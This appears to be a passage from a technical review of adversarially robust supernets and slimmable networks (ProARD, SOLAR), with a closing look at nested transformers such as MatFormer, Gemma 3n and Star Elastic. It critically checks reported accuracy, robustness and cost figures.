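RSLAD used 300 training epochs, compared with 200 for ARD and 100 for the first two methods, but longer training explains little of the difference. When Zi and colleagues trained ResNet-18 for 300 epochs with TRADES and ARD, it reached only 49.50% and 49.70%, respectively. RSLAD is therefore a baseline two to three points stronger than TRADES for a small network trained alone, so a supernet that uses RSLAD has to beat dedicated networks also trained with RSLAD.

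The teacher has to be robust itself. The ResNet-18 student scored 42.87% under AutoAttack when trained with soft labels from an ordinary teacher, but 47.88% with smoothed correct labels. Replacing the teacher's outputs on clean images with its outputs on attacked images lowered the student's score from 51.49% to 49.79%. However, *DARD* (2025) describes a method for compact students that uses the teacher's outputs on both clean and attacked images.

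Dropping the correct labels altogether may not be ideal either. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022) reports RSLAD experiments in which correct labels raised the student's clean accuracy, soft labels raised its robustness, and a roughly equal mixture gave the best balance.

A supernet's natural teacher is its own largest network, which may be only a few times larger than its students, but this doesn't seem to limit the students much. Zi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 student with each of six teachers. With another ResNet-18 as its teacher, the student reached 50.75% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly more than the teacher's own 49.23%. The best result, 51.49%, came from a WideResNet-34-10 teacher. The largest teacher, WideResNet-70-16, scored 57.20% itself, but its student reached only 50.27%. Zi and colleagues conclude that a teacher can be too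 complex for its student. However, the students' results span only 1.2 points, so it is safer to conclude that the size of a robust teacher matters little for a student of this size.

### What varies in the ProARD supernets

Mousavi and colleagues built one supernet from ResNet blocks and another from MobileNet blocks, and trained each on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The ResNet blocks narrow their input, filter it and widen it again. The ResNet supernet's sub-networks have width factors of 0.65, 0.8 or 1 and expansion ratios of 0.2, 0.25 or 0.35. Their depth settings are 0, 1 or 2, presumably the number of blocks added to a fixed minimum in each stage.

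The width factor and expansion ratio multiply to reduce the number of channels inside a block. A block with 256 channels at its ends has about 90 inside at the largest expansion ratio. At width factor 0.65 and expansion ratio 0.2, it has about 166 at its ends and 33 inside. This smallest version has about 21,000 weights in its three convolutions instead of 119,000, or 17%, compared with the quarter that a slimmable network keeps at width factor 0.5.

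The *ProARD* code is on Hugging Face and builds on the code for once-for-all networks. Its model definitions give the MobileNet supernet the same depth, expansion and filter options as the original once-for-all network. The number of channels entering and leaving each MobileNet block is the same in every sub-network, so only the ResNet supernet varies in width as a slimmable network does. The figure of more than 10¹⁹ sub-networks comes from the once-for-all calculation, which fits the MobileNet supernet. The ResNet supernet has different depth settings, so its count is probably different.

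### Training in stages

ProARD training goes as follows:

1. Train the largest network alone with TRADES for 300 epochs, using PGD-10 and the usual limit of 8/255.
2. For 120 epochs, train sub-networks of different widths (or filter sizes, for MobileNet) at full depth and full expansion.
3. For another 120 epochs, vary the depth as well.
4. For a final 120 epochs, vary the expansion ratio too.

In the last three stages, the training program draws random sub-networks from those allowed so far and updates the shared weights to lower the RSLAD loss, with the largest network as the teacher. That loss uses attacks against the student, so each sub-network trains on images that are hard for it. This avoids the weakness that Hu and colleagues found in early exits trained only on attacks against the final exit.

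It isn't entirely clear whether the teacher changes during the shrinking stages. Mousavi and colleagues describe teacher and students as training jointly on shared weights, so every update for a student would also change the teacher. But the code has a separate program for training the teacher, which suggests that a finished copy supplies the soft labels while the supernet's largest network keeps changing. The difference could matter under attack. *CIARD* (2025) identifies deterioration of the robust teacher as a problem in distillation and proposes continually retraining the teacher on adversarial images. A frozen copy would avoid this deterioration, but it wouldn't protect the largest sub-network, which still shares weights with all the others.

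### Random against progressive sampling

Mousavi and colleagues first tried a simpler method, training the largest network with TRADES and then distilling it into sub-networks drawn at random from all sizes. They tested 2,000 sub-networks of the resulting ResNet supernet on CIFAR-10, and most were far less accurate and less robust than a standard ResNet-50 trained alone with TRADES. Even the most accurate sub-network was 13.34 and 12.58 points lower, apparently in clean and robust accuracy respectively. If the comparison is with the ResNet-50 in their main results, this sub-network had about 71% clean accuracy and 40% under PGD-20.

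Progressive sampling did much better. They compared the best of 1,000 sub-networks from each method:

| Supernet (CIFAR-10) | Gain in highest clean accuracy (points) | Gain in highest robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 13 | 14 |
| MobileNet | 10 | 5 |

These gains are far larger than the three to four points of clean accuracy that Cai and colleagues gained from progressive shrinking on ImageNet. The comparison doesn't show that attacks make interference between sub-networks several times worse, because Mousavi and colleagues don't say how long they trained with random sampling. ProARD runs 360 epochs of distillation after training the largest network. If the random version had only 120, much of the gap could come from shorter training. The code includes a separate program for training without progressive sampling, but the published instructions don't specify the number of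 epochs for it.

Random sampling is also unlikely to be harmful in itself, because ProARD varies all the settings in its last stage and so samples at random from the whole supernet, just as the failed method did. The two differ in what the weights have already learned and how much training they have had. On clean images, Sahni and colleagues also got good results without adding sub-networks in stages, as did *BigNAS*.

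Random sampling also did surprisingly badly for the best sub-networks. Interference should hurt small sub-networks most, because they have the least capacity and depend on weights that every other sub-network also changes. Large ones resemble the teacher, which had just finished 300 epochs of adversarial training. A 13-point loss for the best of 2,000 sub-networks suggests a problem with the training as a whole, such as too few epochs or an unsuitable learning rate. To isolate the effect of sampling order, a researcher would give both methods the same trained weights, teacher and 360 epochs. Until someone does this, the 13- and 14-point differences are better evidence that ProARD works than of how much the stages contribute.

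### Predicting accuracy and robustness

Mousavi and colleagues extended Cai and colleagues' accuracy predictor to cover robustness, to help developers pick one sub-network for each device. They measured the clean accuracy and PGD-20 accuracy of 2,000 sub-networks, then trained a small fully connected network to predict both from the width (or filter size), depth and expansion settings.

On 300 other sub-networks, the typical error was about 0.7 points for both clean and robust accuracy. This is small enough to discard weak candidates, but it's as large as some of the differences between ProARD and its baselines. It's also more than three times the 0.21 points that Cai and colleagues reported for clean accuracy.

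The search uses NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm for problems with more than one goal. It starts with a random population of sub-networks and repeats the following for 100 generations:

1. Predict the clean and robust accuracy of every candidate.
2. Rank the candidates by dominance, the same kind of comparison as in TAM-NAS but with two measures.
3. Among equally ranked candidates, prefer those with few close neighbours, so that the population keeps a range of trade-offs.
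4. Combine and slightly alter the preferred candidates to make new ones, within the limit on computation.

Suppose the first of three candidates has a predicted clean accuracy of 86% and a predicted robust accuracy of 53%, the second has 85% and 54%, and the third has 84% and 52%. The first is more accurate on clean images and the second is more robust, so neither dominates the other and the search can keep both. The third ranks lower because it is worse than the other two on both measures.

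A search like this tends to favour sub-networks whose scores the predictor overestimates, so the final choice needs to be tested with a direct attack. The main results appear to come from direct tests, since they include an attack the predictor wasn't trained on. Mousavi and colleagues don't say which images they used to train the predictor. If they used the test images, the sub-networks found by the search would have a slight advantage over dedicated networks, which weren't selected this way.

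### The chosen students against dedicated networks

Mousavi and colleagues claim that ProARD matches or exceeds the accuracy and robustness of separately trained networks that use the same computation. The table gives their results for the standard ResNet-50 and MobileNetV3, trained separately with TRADES or RSLAD, and for the sub-networks that the search selected. The separately trained RSLAD networks had WideResNet-34-10 as their teacher. The ProARD sub-networks use inherited weights without fine-tuning.

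| Dataset | Network and training | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, TRADES | 23.52 | 84.7 | 52.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, RSLAD | 23.52 | 86.0 | 52.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet sub-network, ProARD | 24.94 | 87.0 | 54.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV3, TRADES | 4.21 | 80.0 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV3, RSLAD | 4.21 | 81.2 | 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNet sub-network, ProARD | 5.28 | 80.6 | 50.9 |
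| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, TRADES | 23.71 | 54.6 | 25.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, RSLAD | 23.71 | 55.3 | 26.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet sub-network, ProARD | 27.24 | 60.1 | 25.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV3, TRADES | 4.33 | 53.4 | 27.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV3, RSLAD | 4.33 | 54.9 | 28.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNet sub-network, ProARD | 5.41 | 55.3 | 27.8 |

The claim holds against TRADES in all four cases, although the ResNet sub-network is only 0.1 points more robust on CIFAR-100. It doesn't hold against RSLAD, the fairer baseline. On CIFAR-100, the ProARD sub-networks are 0.6 and 0.9 points less robust than the dedicated networks. On CIFAR-10, the MobileNet sub-network is 0.6 points less accurate on clean images. Only the CIFAR-10 ResNet sub-network is clearly better on both measures.

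Even so, this is the best evidence so far that inherited weights can be about as robust as separately trained ones. None of the four sub-networks falls a full point below its RSLAD baseline in robust accuracy. Ning and colleagues tested only one architecture with both inherited and retrained weights, and the inherited weights scored about 7.8 points lower, averaged over clean and robust accuracy. Their supernet was trained without a robust teacher or stages, so ProARD's training may well account for much of the improvement.

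The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of weight sharing. The dedicated networks have standard architectures, while the ProARD sub-networks have architectures chosen by search and 6% to 25% more parameters at the same computation. Mousavi and colleagues regard the extra capacity as a benefit of the search, which is reasonable when speed is the limit, but less so when memory is. A good architecture could be offsetting a loss of a few points from sharing, since robustness varied so much with architecture in Huang, Wang and colleagues' experiments. Training each chosen architecture alone with RSLAD would settle this, as retraining did for the clean sub-networks in *BigNAS*.

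The dedicated networks also look weak beside earlier results. Zi and colleagues' RSLAD ResNet-18, a much smaller network than ResNet-50, had 54.24% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the harder of their two 20-step PGD attacks. This is 1.6 points above the RSLAD ResNet-50 that Mousavi and colleagues trained, and equal to the ProARD sub-network. On CIFAR-100, their RSLAD ResNet-18 reached 31.08%, about five points above the ProARD ResNet sub-network, though it had a larger teacher. The ProARD sub-networks partly offset this with higher clean accuracy than the ResNet-18 students, by 3.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 on CIFAR-100. Differences in training and attack details could also explain part of the gap. But a user who wanted one robust network for CIFAR-100 would probably do better with a well-trained ResNet-18 than with the ProARD ResNet sub-network.

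### What stronger attacks might change

Mousavi and colleagues tested the chosen sub-networks only with PGD-20 and the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Their published code can run AutoAttack, but the paper includes no AutoAttack results. The robust accuracy of Zi and colleagues' RSLAD students was about three points lower under AutoAttack than under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10, and more than four points lower on CIFAR-100. A similar drop would put the ProARD ResNet sub-network near 51% on CIFAR-10.

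The ranking is less certain than the size of the drop. ProARD and RSLAD differ by 0.4 to 0.9 points in three of the four cases, and in other distillation studies, half-point differences under PGD have reversed under AutoAttack. The CIFAR-10 ResNet sub-network's 1.6-point lead is more likely to hold under AutoAttack, but Mousavi and colleagues report no repeated runs for it.

The MobileNet results on CIFAR-100 deserve particular caution. The ProARD sub-network scored 28.6% under FGSM and 27.8% under PGD-20, so the 19 extra steps lowered its accuracy by only 0.8 points. The gap was 0.4 points for the dedicated RSLAD network (29.1% against 28.7%) and 3.6 points for a distilled MobileNetV2 in Zi and colleagues' tests. A small gap can mean that the loss changes almost linearly within the allowed limit, so a single step already finds nearly the worst image. It can also mean that PGD is failing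 to find good directions. AutoAttack would help to distinguish between these explanations because one of its attacks uses no gradients.

Mousavi and colleagues also didn't test whether an image altered to fool one student fools another. All the students learn from the largest network, which is similar to the setup that made attacks transfer more between exits in the *NEO-KD* experiments.

### The small students

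The chosen students are the size of a ResNet-50 or a full MobileNetV3. A supernet is most useful for devices that can't run such large networks, but the paper's evidence for smaller students is mainly scatter plots of clean against robust accuracy. The plots show that ProARD greatly improves the whole population of students over random sampling, but not how accuracy and robustness depend on size.

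The plots probably don't include the smallest students at all. In the MobileNet supernet, the smallest student has two layers in each of its five units, and each of the ten layers has the lowest expansion ratio and the smallest filters. That takes 25 choices, each with three options. If the program makes each choice independently and with equal probability, it draws this student about once in

$$3^{25}\approx 8.5\times 10^{11}$$

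attempts. A sample of 2,000 would consist almost entirely of medium-sized students. The same applies to training, where random draws would almost never produce the smallest student, so its accuracy depends on weights tuned for others.

Mousavi and colleagues didn't use Yu and Huang's sandwich rule, which trains the smallest sub-network at every step and would take little to add to the last stage of ProARD. It is unknown whether the rule's benefit on clean images would carry over to robust accuracy, but the quarter-width failure in OATS suggests that small sub-networks need more training to withstand attacks.

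Mousavi and colleagues tested the effect of width alone on three students from the CIFAR-10 ResNet supernet, all with full depth and full expansion. The narrowest, at width factor 0.65, was nearly as accurate and robust as the largest network trained with TRADES. This is encouraging, but a reduction to 0.65 is mild, and even halving the width made little difference to Wu and colleagues' separately trained TRADES networks. A student that is narrow, shallow and low in expansion at once would be a much harder test.

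### Is it sixty times cheaper?

Mousavi and colleagues report that ProARD takes 60 times fewer GPU hours than RSLAD when a developer needs networks for 50 devices. The saving is real, but the number of training epochs suggests that it's considerably smaller. Zi and colleagues trained each RSLAD student for 300 epochs, so 50 students would need 15,000. ProARD needs 300 + 3 × 120 = 660. The ratio is

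$$\frac{50\times 300}{300+3\times 120}\approx 23$$

Even if the three shrinking stages took no time, the ratio would be 50, because the largest network alone trains for 300 epochs. The ratio would reach 60 only if the average epoch for a dedicated student took about 2.6 times as much computation as the average ProARD epoch.

Some differences favour ProARD. A dedicated student's outside teacher has to process every training image once per epoch, and WideResNet-34-10 is so much larger than a MobileNet that this could add substantially to the computation. The developer also has to train that teacher, though only once for all 50 students. Other differences work against ProARD. Many of the 50 devices would need small networks, which train faster than the supernet's largest network, and training several sub-networks per step would increase the computation in each of the supernet's epochs. Mousavi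 and colleagues don't break down the GPU hours, so readers can't tell how these differences combine to give the figure of 60.

The total may also leave out the predictor. Training it requires running PGD-20 against 2,000 sub-networks. If Mousavi and colleagues used all 10,000 test images, that took

$$2{,}000\times 10{,}000\times 20 = 4\times 10^{8}$$

gradient computations. An epoch of training on 50,000 images with PGD-10 takes about 600,000, counting ten for the attack on each image and two for the losses. Collecting the predictor's data would then be equivalent to roughly 670 epochs, as much as training the supernet itself, and the saving for 50 devices would fall to about 11-fold. With 1,000 images, it would be equivalent to only 67 epochs. A developer could also skip the predictor and test a few dozen sub-networks of the right size directly, at the risk of missing the best one.

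On these estimates, the supernet takes fewer epochs than separate RSLAD training for three or more devices, or for five or more if the predictor's data takes 670 epochs. Each further device needs only a quick search and a direct test under attack. By Cai and colleagues' figures, the clean once-for-all network had to serve about seven devices before it took less training than separate networks. ProARD is therefore a good choice for a manufacturer with many kinds of device, provided that the small students turn out to be as robust as the large ones.

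## 2025–2026: Separate output layers for each width, and nested language models

ProARD varies so many settings at once that its smallest sub-networks get almost no direct training. *SOLAR*, a 2025 preprint that appeared at the computer vision conference WACV in 2026, returns to the simpler design of OATS, in which only the width varies and every width trains at every step. Tareen, Fan and colleagues made one change, giving each width its own output layer. They report higher robust accuracy than OATS on four image datasets, with sub-networks as narrow as an eighth of the full width.

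### The last layer that all widths share

The output layer turns a network's final features into a score for each class. A full-width ResNet-34 has 512 final features, so with ten classes its output layer has 5,120 weights, plus one constant per class. In a slimmable network, the sub-network at width factor 1/8 has 64 final features and uses the 640 weights that go with them. If the network runs at eight widths, the same 640 weights have to work for all of them.

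The gradient for one image shows how the widths can conflict. For class c and feature k, it is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ck}} = (p_c - y_c)\,h_k$$

where w is the weight, h is the value of the feature, p is the predicted probability of the class, and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose the full network gives the correct class a probability of 95%, the narrowest sub-network gives it 50%, and the feature has the same value in both. The narrow sub-network then pulls on the weight ten times as hard (0.5 against 0.05). Training moves the weight towards what suits the narrow sub-network, although the full network has 448 other features contributing to the same score.

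Separate normalization for each width solves only part of this problem. It can make a feature larger or smaller at each width, but this changes the feature's contribution to all ten class scores by the same factor. For a feature to count more towards "cat" and less towards "dog" at one width, that width needs its own output weights.

Tareen and colleagues conclude that the shared output layer forces incompatible features together. They support this with a plot of normalization statistics from an OATS ResNet-34 with four widths. In the last normalization layer, the statistics were tightly grouped for the narrowest sub-network and spread out for the widest. The plot is weak evidence because the normalization layer records those statistics before it removes the differences between them. Tareen and colleagues also didn't measure whether the widths' gradients conflict at the output layer. The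 better evidence is that accuracy improved when they separated the output layers and kept the other training settings the same.

### Training eight widths

Training follows the OATS procedure, with width factors from 1/8 to 1 in steps of 1/8. When the training program selects a width, it now selects that width's output layer along with its normalization layers. The program still generates a separate PGD-7 attack for each width and updates the weights once after running all eight. The shared convolution weights receive the sum of the eight gradients, while each output layer receives only the gradient from its own width.

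The eight widths together take about 3.2 times as much computation as the full width alone. With nine passes per width, one training step takes about 29 times as much computation as an ordinary one, compared with sixteen times for OATS with three widths. The separate output layers add almost no computation. *SOLAR* reports that an eighth-width ResNet-34 needs 18.6 million operations per image whether or not it shares its output layer.

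### The largest gains and the usual ones

The table lists the largest improvement over OATS on each dataset, for any width and λ. All robust accuracies use PGD-7 with the usual limit of 8/255.

| Dataset | Network | Widths trained | Largest clean gain (points) | Largest robust gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | WideResNet-16-8 | 8 | 1.26 | 9.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 8 | 4.71 | 7.71 |
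| STL-10 | WideResNet-40-2 | 4 | 1.67 | 2.72 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 4 | 1.76 | 1.26 |

The gains in robustness are much larger with eight widths than with four. This fits the idea that adding widths increases the interference between them, but the datasets also differ, and Tareen and colleagues didn't compare different numbers of widths on the same dataset in these adversarial experiments. They acknowledge that separate output layers help little when a supernet has only two or three widths, so the original three-width OATS might gain little from them.

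A maximum is also a poor guide to the typical improvement. On SVHN, the smallest sub-network takes up 387 KB and reaches 94.01% clean accuracy and 53.08% robust accuracy. It improves on OATS by 0.57 and 1.57 points, far less than the 9.01 in the table. The clean and robust accuracies may also come from different settings. On CIFAR-10, every width has its best clean accuracy at λ = 0 and its best robust accuracy at λ = 1.

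The appendix gives exact CIFAR-10 figures for four of the eight widths. The table below shows three of the six values of λ.

| Width factor | λ | Clean, OATS (%) | Clean, separate output layers (%) | Robust, OATS (%) | Robust, separate output layers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 83.12 | 87.83 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 80.71 | 81.43 | 25.51 | 30.35 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 73.90 | 75.23 | 37.81 | 41.50 |
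| 0.5 | 0 | 87.94 | 91.20 | 0.89 | 2.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 85.90 | 85.95 | 33.10 | 40.42 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 80.12 | 81.65 | 44.58 | 47.48 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 89.96 | 91.88 | 1.31 | 4.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 87.65 | 87.46 | 36.23 | 43.94 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 82.66 | 84.20 | 46.85 | 49.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 90.24 | 91.90 | 0.87 | 5.14 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 88.13 | 87.76 | 37.18 | 43.98 |
| 1 | 1 | 83.27 | 84.34 | 47.48 | 49.47 |

Across the 24 combinations of width and λ, clean accuracy rose by an average of 0.9 points and robust accuracy by 4.4 points. Robust accuracy rose in every combination, and clean accuracy fell in four, by at most 0.37 points.

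Tareen and colleagues' claim that smaller sub-networks generally gain more is true of clean accuracy, but for robust accuracy it holds only at λ = 1, where the gain shrinks from 3.7 points at quarter width to 2.0 at full width. Averaged over all values of λ, the quarter-width sub-network gained the least robust accuracy, 3.6 points, while the other three gained between 4.5 and 4.8.

### The quarter-width sub-network again

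OATS left out width factor 0.25 because its robust accuracy was too low to be meaningful. In this experiment, a quarter-width sub-network reached 41.50%, which is low but far above the 10% expected from guessing. Separate output layers can't be the main reason for the difference, because the version with a shared output layer already reached 37.81%. Something else must have changed, such as the training settings or the standard for "meaningful", but OATS gives no figure for the width it dropped, so there is no way to tell which.

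At λ = 1, the quarter-width sub-network with its own output layer is 8.0 points less robust than the full network, compared with 9.7 points when they share one. Much of the remaining gap could be due to size. Wu and colleagues found a gap of 7.6 points between separately trained networks with widening factors of 5 and 1, each at its best robustness weight. Their networks, training and attack were different, so the similarity is only suggestive, but there is no sign here that weight sharing is especially harmful at this width. Neither Tareen and colleagues nor the OATS researchers report results for a quarter-width network trained alone.

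The robustness of the whole supernet is also rather low. Its half-width sub-network scored 47.48% under PGD-7, whereas Kundu and colleagues' FLOATS slim scored 55.44% at half width with the same architecture, dataset and attack. FLOATS slim's noisy weights may make PGD less effective, which could account for part of the eight-point difference. But its half-width sub-network also shares weights with only one other width, so it would be worth checking whether training eight widths together lowers robustness for all of them, since a developer with only two kinds of device has no reason to train the other six.

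### How far to trust PGD-7 here

The largest robust gains on CIFAR-10 occur at λ = 0.1, where attacked images have a tenth of the weight in the loss. PGD results are also hardest to trust at this setting, because the OATS normalization layer for nonzero λ handles both clean and attacked images. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that such sharing can make PGD figures far too high. The gains of 2.0 to 3.7 points at λ = 1, where the loss counts only attacked images, are a safer estimate of the benefit.

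Separate output layers could also make PGD less effective. Giving a width its own output layer makes it easier for its class scores to grow, and Croce and Hein showed that large scores can mislead a cross-entropy attack. There's no evidence that this happened, but the adversarial results in *SOLAR* can't rule it out because they are all for PGD-7, the same attack used in training. Results from AutoAttack could rule it out.

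Tareen and colleagues also report the best of several runs, chosen by validation accuracy, and don't give the number of runs or the spread between them. This tends to raise the figures for both methods, so the effect should partly cancel out. Repeated runs varied little in Wu and colleagues' width study, so selection is unlikely to explain a gain of three points, but it could easily explain many of the smaller differences in clean accuracy.

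### Slimmable networks without adversarial training

Tareen and colleagues also added separate output layers to ordinary slimmable networks. On CIFAR-10, with 16 widths, clean accuracy rose by 0.02 to 2.67 points at every width in all three architectures they tested, and MobileNetV2 gained the most. On CIFAR-100, with eight widths, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.21 points to a gain of 1.65, and accuracy fell slightly at width 1/8 in all three architectures.

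For ResNet-34, the gain on CIFAR-100 grew steadily from −0.05 points at the narrowest width to 1.65 at full width. On TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, it was 1.11 points at the narrowest width and 2.93 at the widest. This pattern matches the gradient example, in which the narrow networks interfere with the training of the wide ones. But in the adversarial experiment on CIFAR-10, the gains in clean accuracy shrank as width increased, so it's still unclear which widths a shared output layer harms most.

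They then fine-tuned six pairs of sub-networks, with one of each pair taken from a supernet with a shared output layer and the other from a supernet with separate output layers. In all six pairs, the sub-network from the shared-layer supernet was less accurate after fine-tuning than the other was before fine-tuning. For example, fine-tuning the MobileNetV2 sub-networks at width 2/16 raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 86.24% to 87.17% for the one from the shared-layer supernet, and from 88.91% to 89.59% for the other.

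This result is surprising if the output layer is the only problem, because a sub-network no longer shares its output layer during fine-tuning and should be able to correct those weights quickly. Tareen and colleagues think that separate output layers lead the rest of the network to learn better features, which fine-tuning doesn't replace. Too little fine-tuning could also explain the result, and they don't say how long it lasted. A more direct test would be to freeze everything but the output layers in a trained supernet, retrain the output layer for each width, and measure how much accuracy returns. None of the fine-tuned networks had adversarial training, so the experiment also can't show whether an advantage in robustness would last through fine-tuning.

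### Storage, and supernets that vary more than width

Separate output layers make the supernet larger, but a sub-network copied to a device stays the same size because it needs only its own output layer. For the slimmable networks on CIFAR-10, separate output layers for eight widths increased the number of parameters by between 0.08% (ResNet-34) and 1.91% (MobileNetV2). With 64 widths, the increases were 0.74% and 12.32%.

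These percentages are small partly because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes. MobileNetV2 has 1,280 final features, so on ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, a full-width output layer has 1.28 million weights. Seven more output layers, for widths 1/8 to 7/8, would add

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{8}+\tfrac{2}{8}+\dots+\tfrac{7}{8}\right)\times 1.28\ \text{million} \approx 4.5\ \text{million}$$

weights. That would more than double the size of the supernet. Tareen and colleagues list ImageNet as future work.

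Tareen and colleagues varied only the width, and their method doesn't extend easily to supernets like ProARD's because no one could store a separate output layer for each of 10¹⁹ sub-networks. A developer could store one for each width and share it between depths and expansion ratios, but the ProARD ResNet supernet has only three widths, and Tareen and colleagues say the method has little benefit with so few.

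### Other slimmable networks of 2026

A brief search found no 2026 studies of adversarial robustness in slimmable or elastic networks besides *SOLAR*, but two studies of efficient supernets describe choices that could be useful in adversarial training.

*Slimmable ConvNeXt* (2026) applies width slimming to ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design that uses layer normalization. Layer normalization computes its statistics from each input instead of keeping running averages that different widths could corrupt. By contrast, OATS with eight widths replaces each original batch normalization layer with sixteen. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had already found that a network without batch normalization can learn from clean and attacked images together, so a slimmable ConvNeXt would be a natural candidate for adversarial training at many widths.

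*Elastic Spiking Transformers for Efficient Gesture Understanding* (2026) concerns networks whose units communicate in pulses. Its training program updates only one size per step and picks larger sizes more often, because equal sampling often left them undertrained. The four sizes together needed about 50% more steps than a single network. An adversarial version would run one attack per step instead of eight, which might greatly reduce the computation needed to train a many-width supernet, but the narrow widths might not train enough to become robust.

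### Nested transformers

Developers of language models now use weight sharing too. A transformer, the usual design for these models, alternates attention layers with feed-forward blocks, which expand their input into a wider hidden layer and then reduce it again. In *MatFormer* (2023), researchers at Google DeepMind and three universities nested several sizes of feed-forward block inside one another:

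$$T_i(x)=\sigma\left(x\,W_1[0{:}m_i]^{\top}\right)W_2[0{:}m_i]$$

Here W₁ and W₂ are the block's two weight matrices, σ is a nonlinear function, and size i uses only the first mᵢ hidden neurons. The four sizes have expansion ratios of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. Each training step picks one size at random for the whole network. After training, a developer can choose a different size for each layer. This gives 4ˡ possible models for l layers, almost all of which were never trained directly.

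All these models have the same number of final features and share one output layer. A language model's output layer scores every word fragment in a large vocabulary, so a separate copy for each size would use a lot of memory.

Unlike most studies of robust supernets, *MatFormer* compares its nested models with models of the same sizes trained separately. All the nested sizes of an 850-million-parameter language model had lower validation loss than their separately trained counterparts. *MatFormer* also tested sampling from many sizes at random, as once-for-all training does. This worked worst near the smallest and largest sizes because random sampling seldom picks them, just as it seldom picks ProARD's smallest students.

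Google put the method into Gemma 3n, an open model for phones. *Introducing Gemma 3n* (Sanseviero and Ballantyne, 2025) explains that Google trained a smaller model, E2B, inside the larger E4B. Google's *Gemma 3n model overview* confirms that E4B contains E2B's parameters. Developers can also extract models of intermediate size by narrowing the feed-forward blocks and skipping layers. Google chose the configurations it recommends by testing candidates on benchmarks such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions.

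NVIDIA does something similar with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Nemotron Elastic* (Taghibakhshi, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2025) nests models of 9 and 6 billion parameters inside one of 12 billion. *Star Elastic* (Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) nests models of 23 and 12 billion inside one of 30 billion. In both cases, the smaller models learn to match the outputs of a frozen copy of the original, and developers can extract these smaller models without fine-tuning.

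The sizes in a nested language model can also interfere with each other. In *Star Elastic*, Taghibakhshi and colleagues first gave three sizes equal shares of the training on long texts. The smaller models improved but the full one got worse, which they call "gradient competition". They therefore changed the shares to 50%, 30% and 20%, from largest to smallest, and the full nested model then roughly matched the original.

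The evidence for the smaller *Star Elastic* models is less complete. The abstract says they match or outperform separately trained models of comparable size, but according to a footnote, NVIDIA never trained separate 23- and 12-billion-parameter versions. The main table compares the smaller models with the original and one outside model, Qwen3-30B, which is about as large as the original.

A brief search found no published test of adversarial robustness or refusal behaviour (whether a model declines harmful requests) in the smaller models cut from any of these transformers. Ordinary benchmark scores are a poor guide to either, because shrinking a model weakens some abilities more than others. In *Star Elastic*, the 12-billion-parameter model kept 89% of the full nested model's score on a mathematics competition and 91% on one measure of instruction following, but only 57% on a test of handling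 airline customers' requests.

The image studies suggest testing whether a small language model that matches its parent on ordinary prompts is easier to manipulate with adversarial ones, like the less robust students in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*. They also suggest testing whether prompts that defeat the small model defeat the large one. In *MatFormer*, the smaller models predicted the same next words as the full model up to 11.5% more consistently than separately trained ones did. This agreement speeds up text generation when a small model drafts and a large one checks, but it might also help attacks transfer. A company that publishes the small model and sells access to the large one should try adversarial prompts on both.
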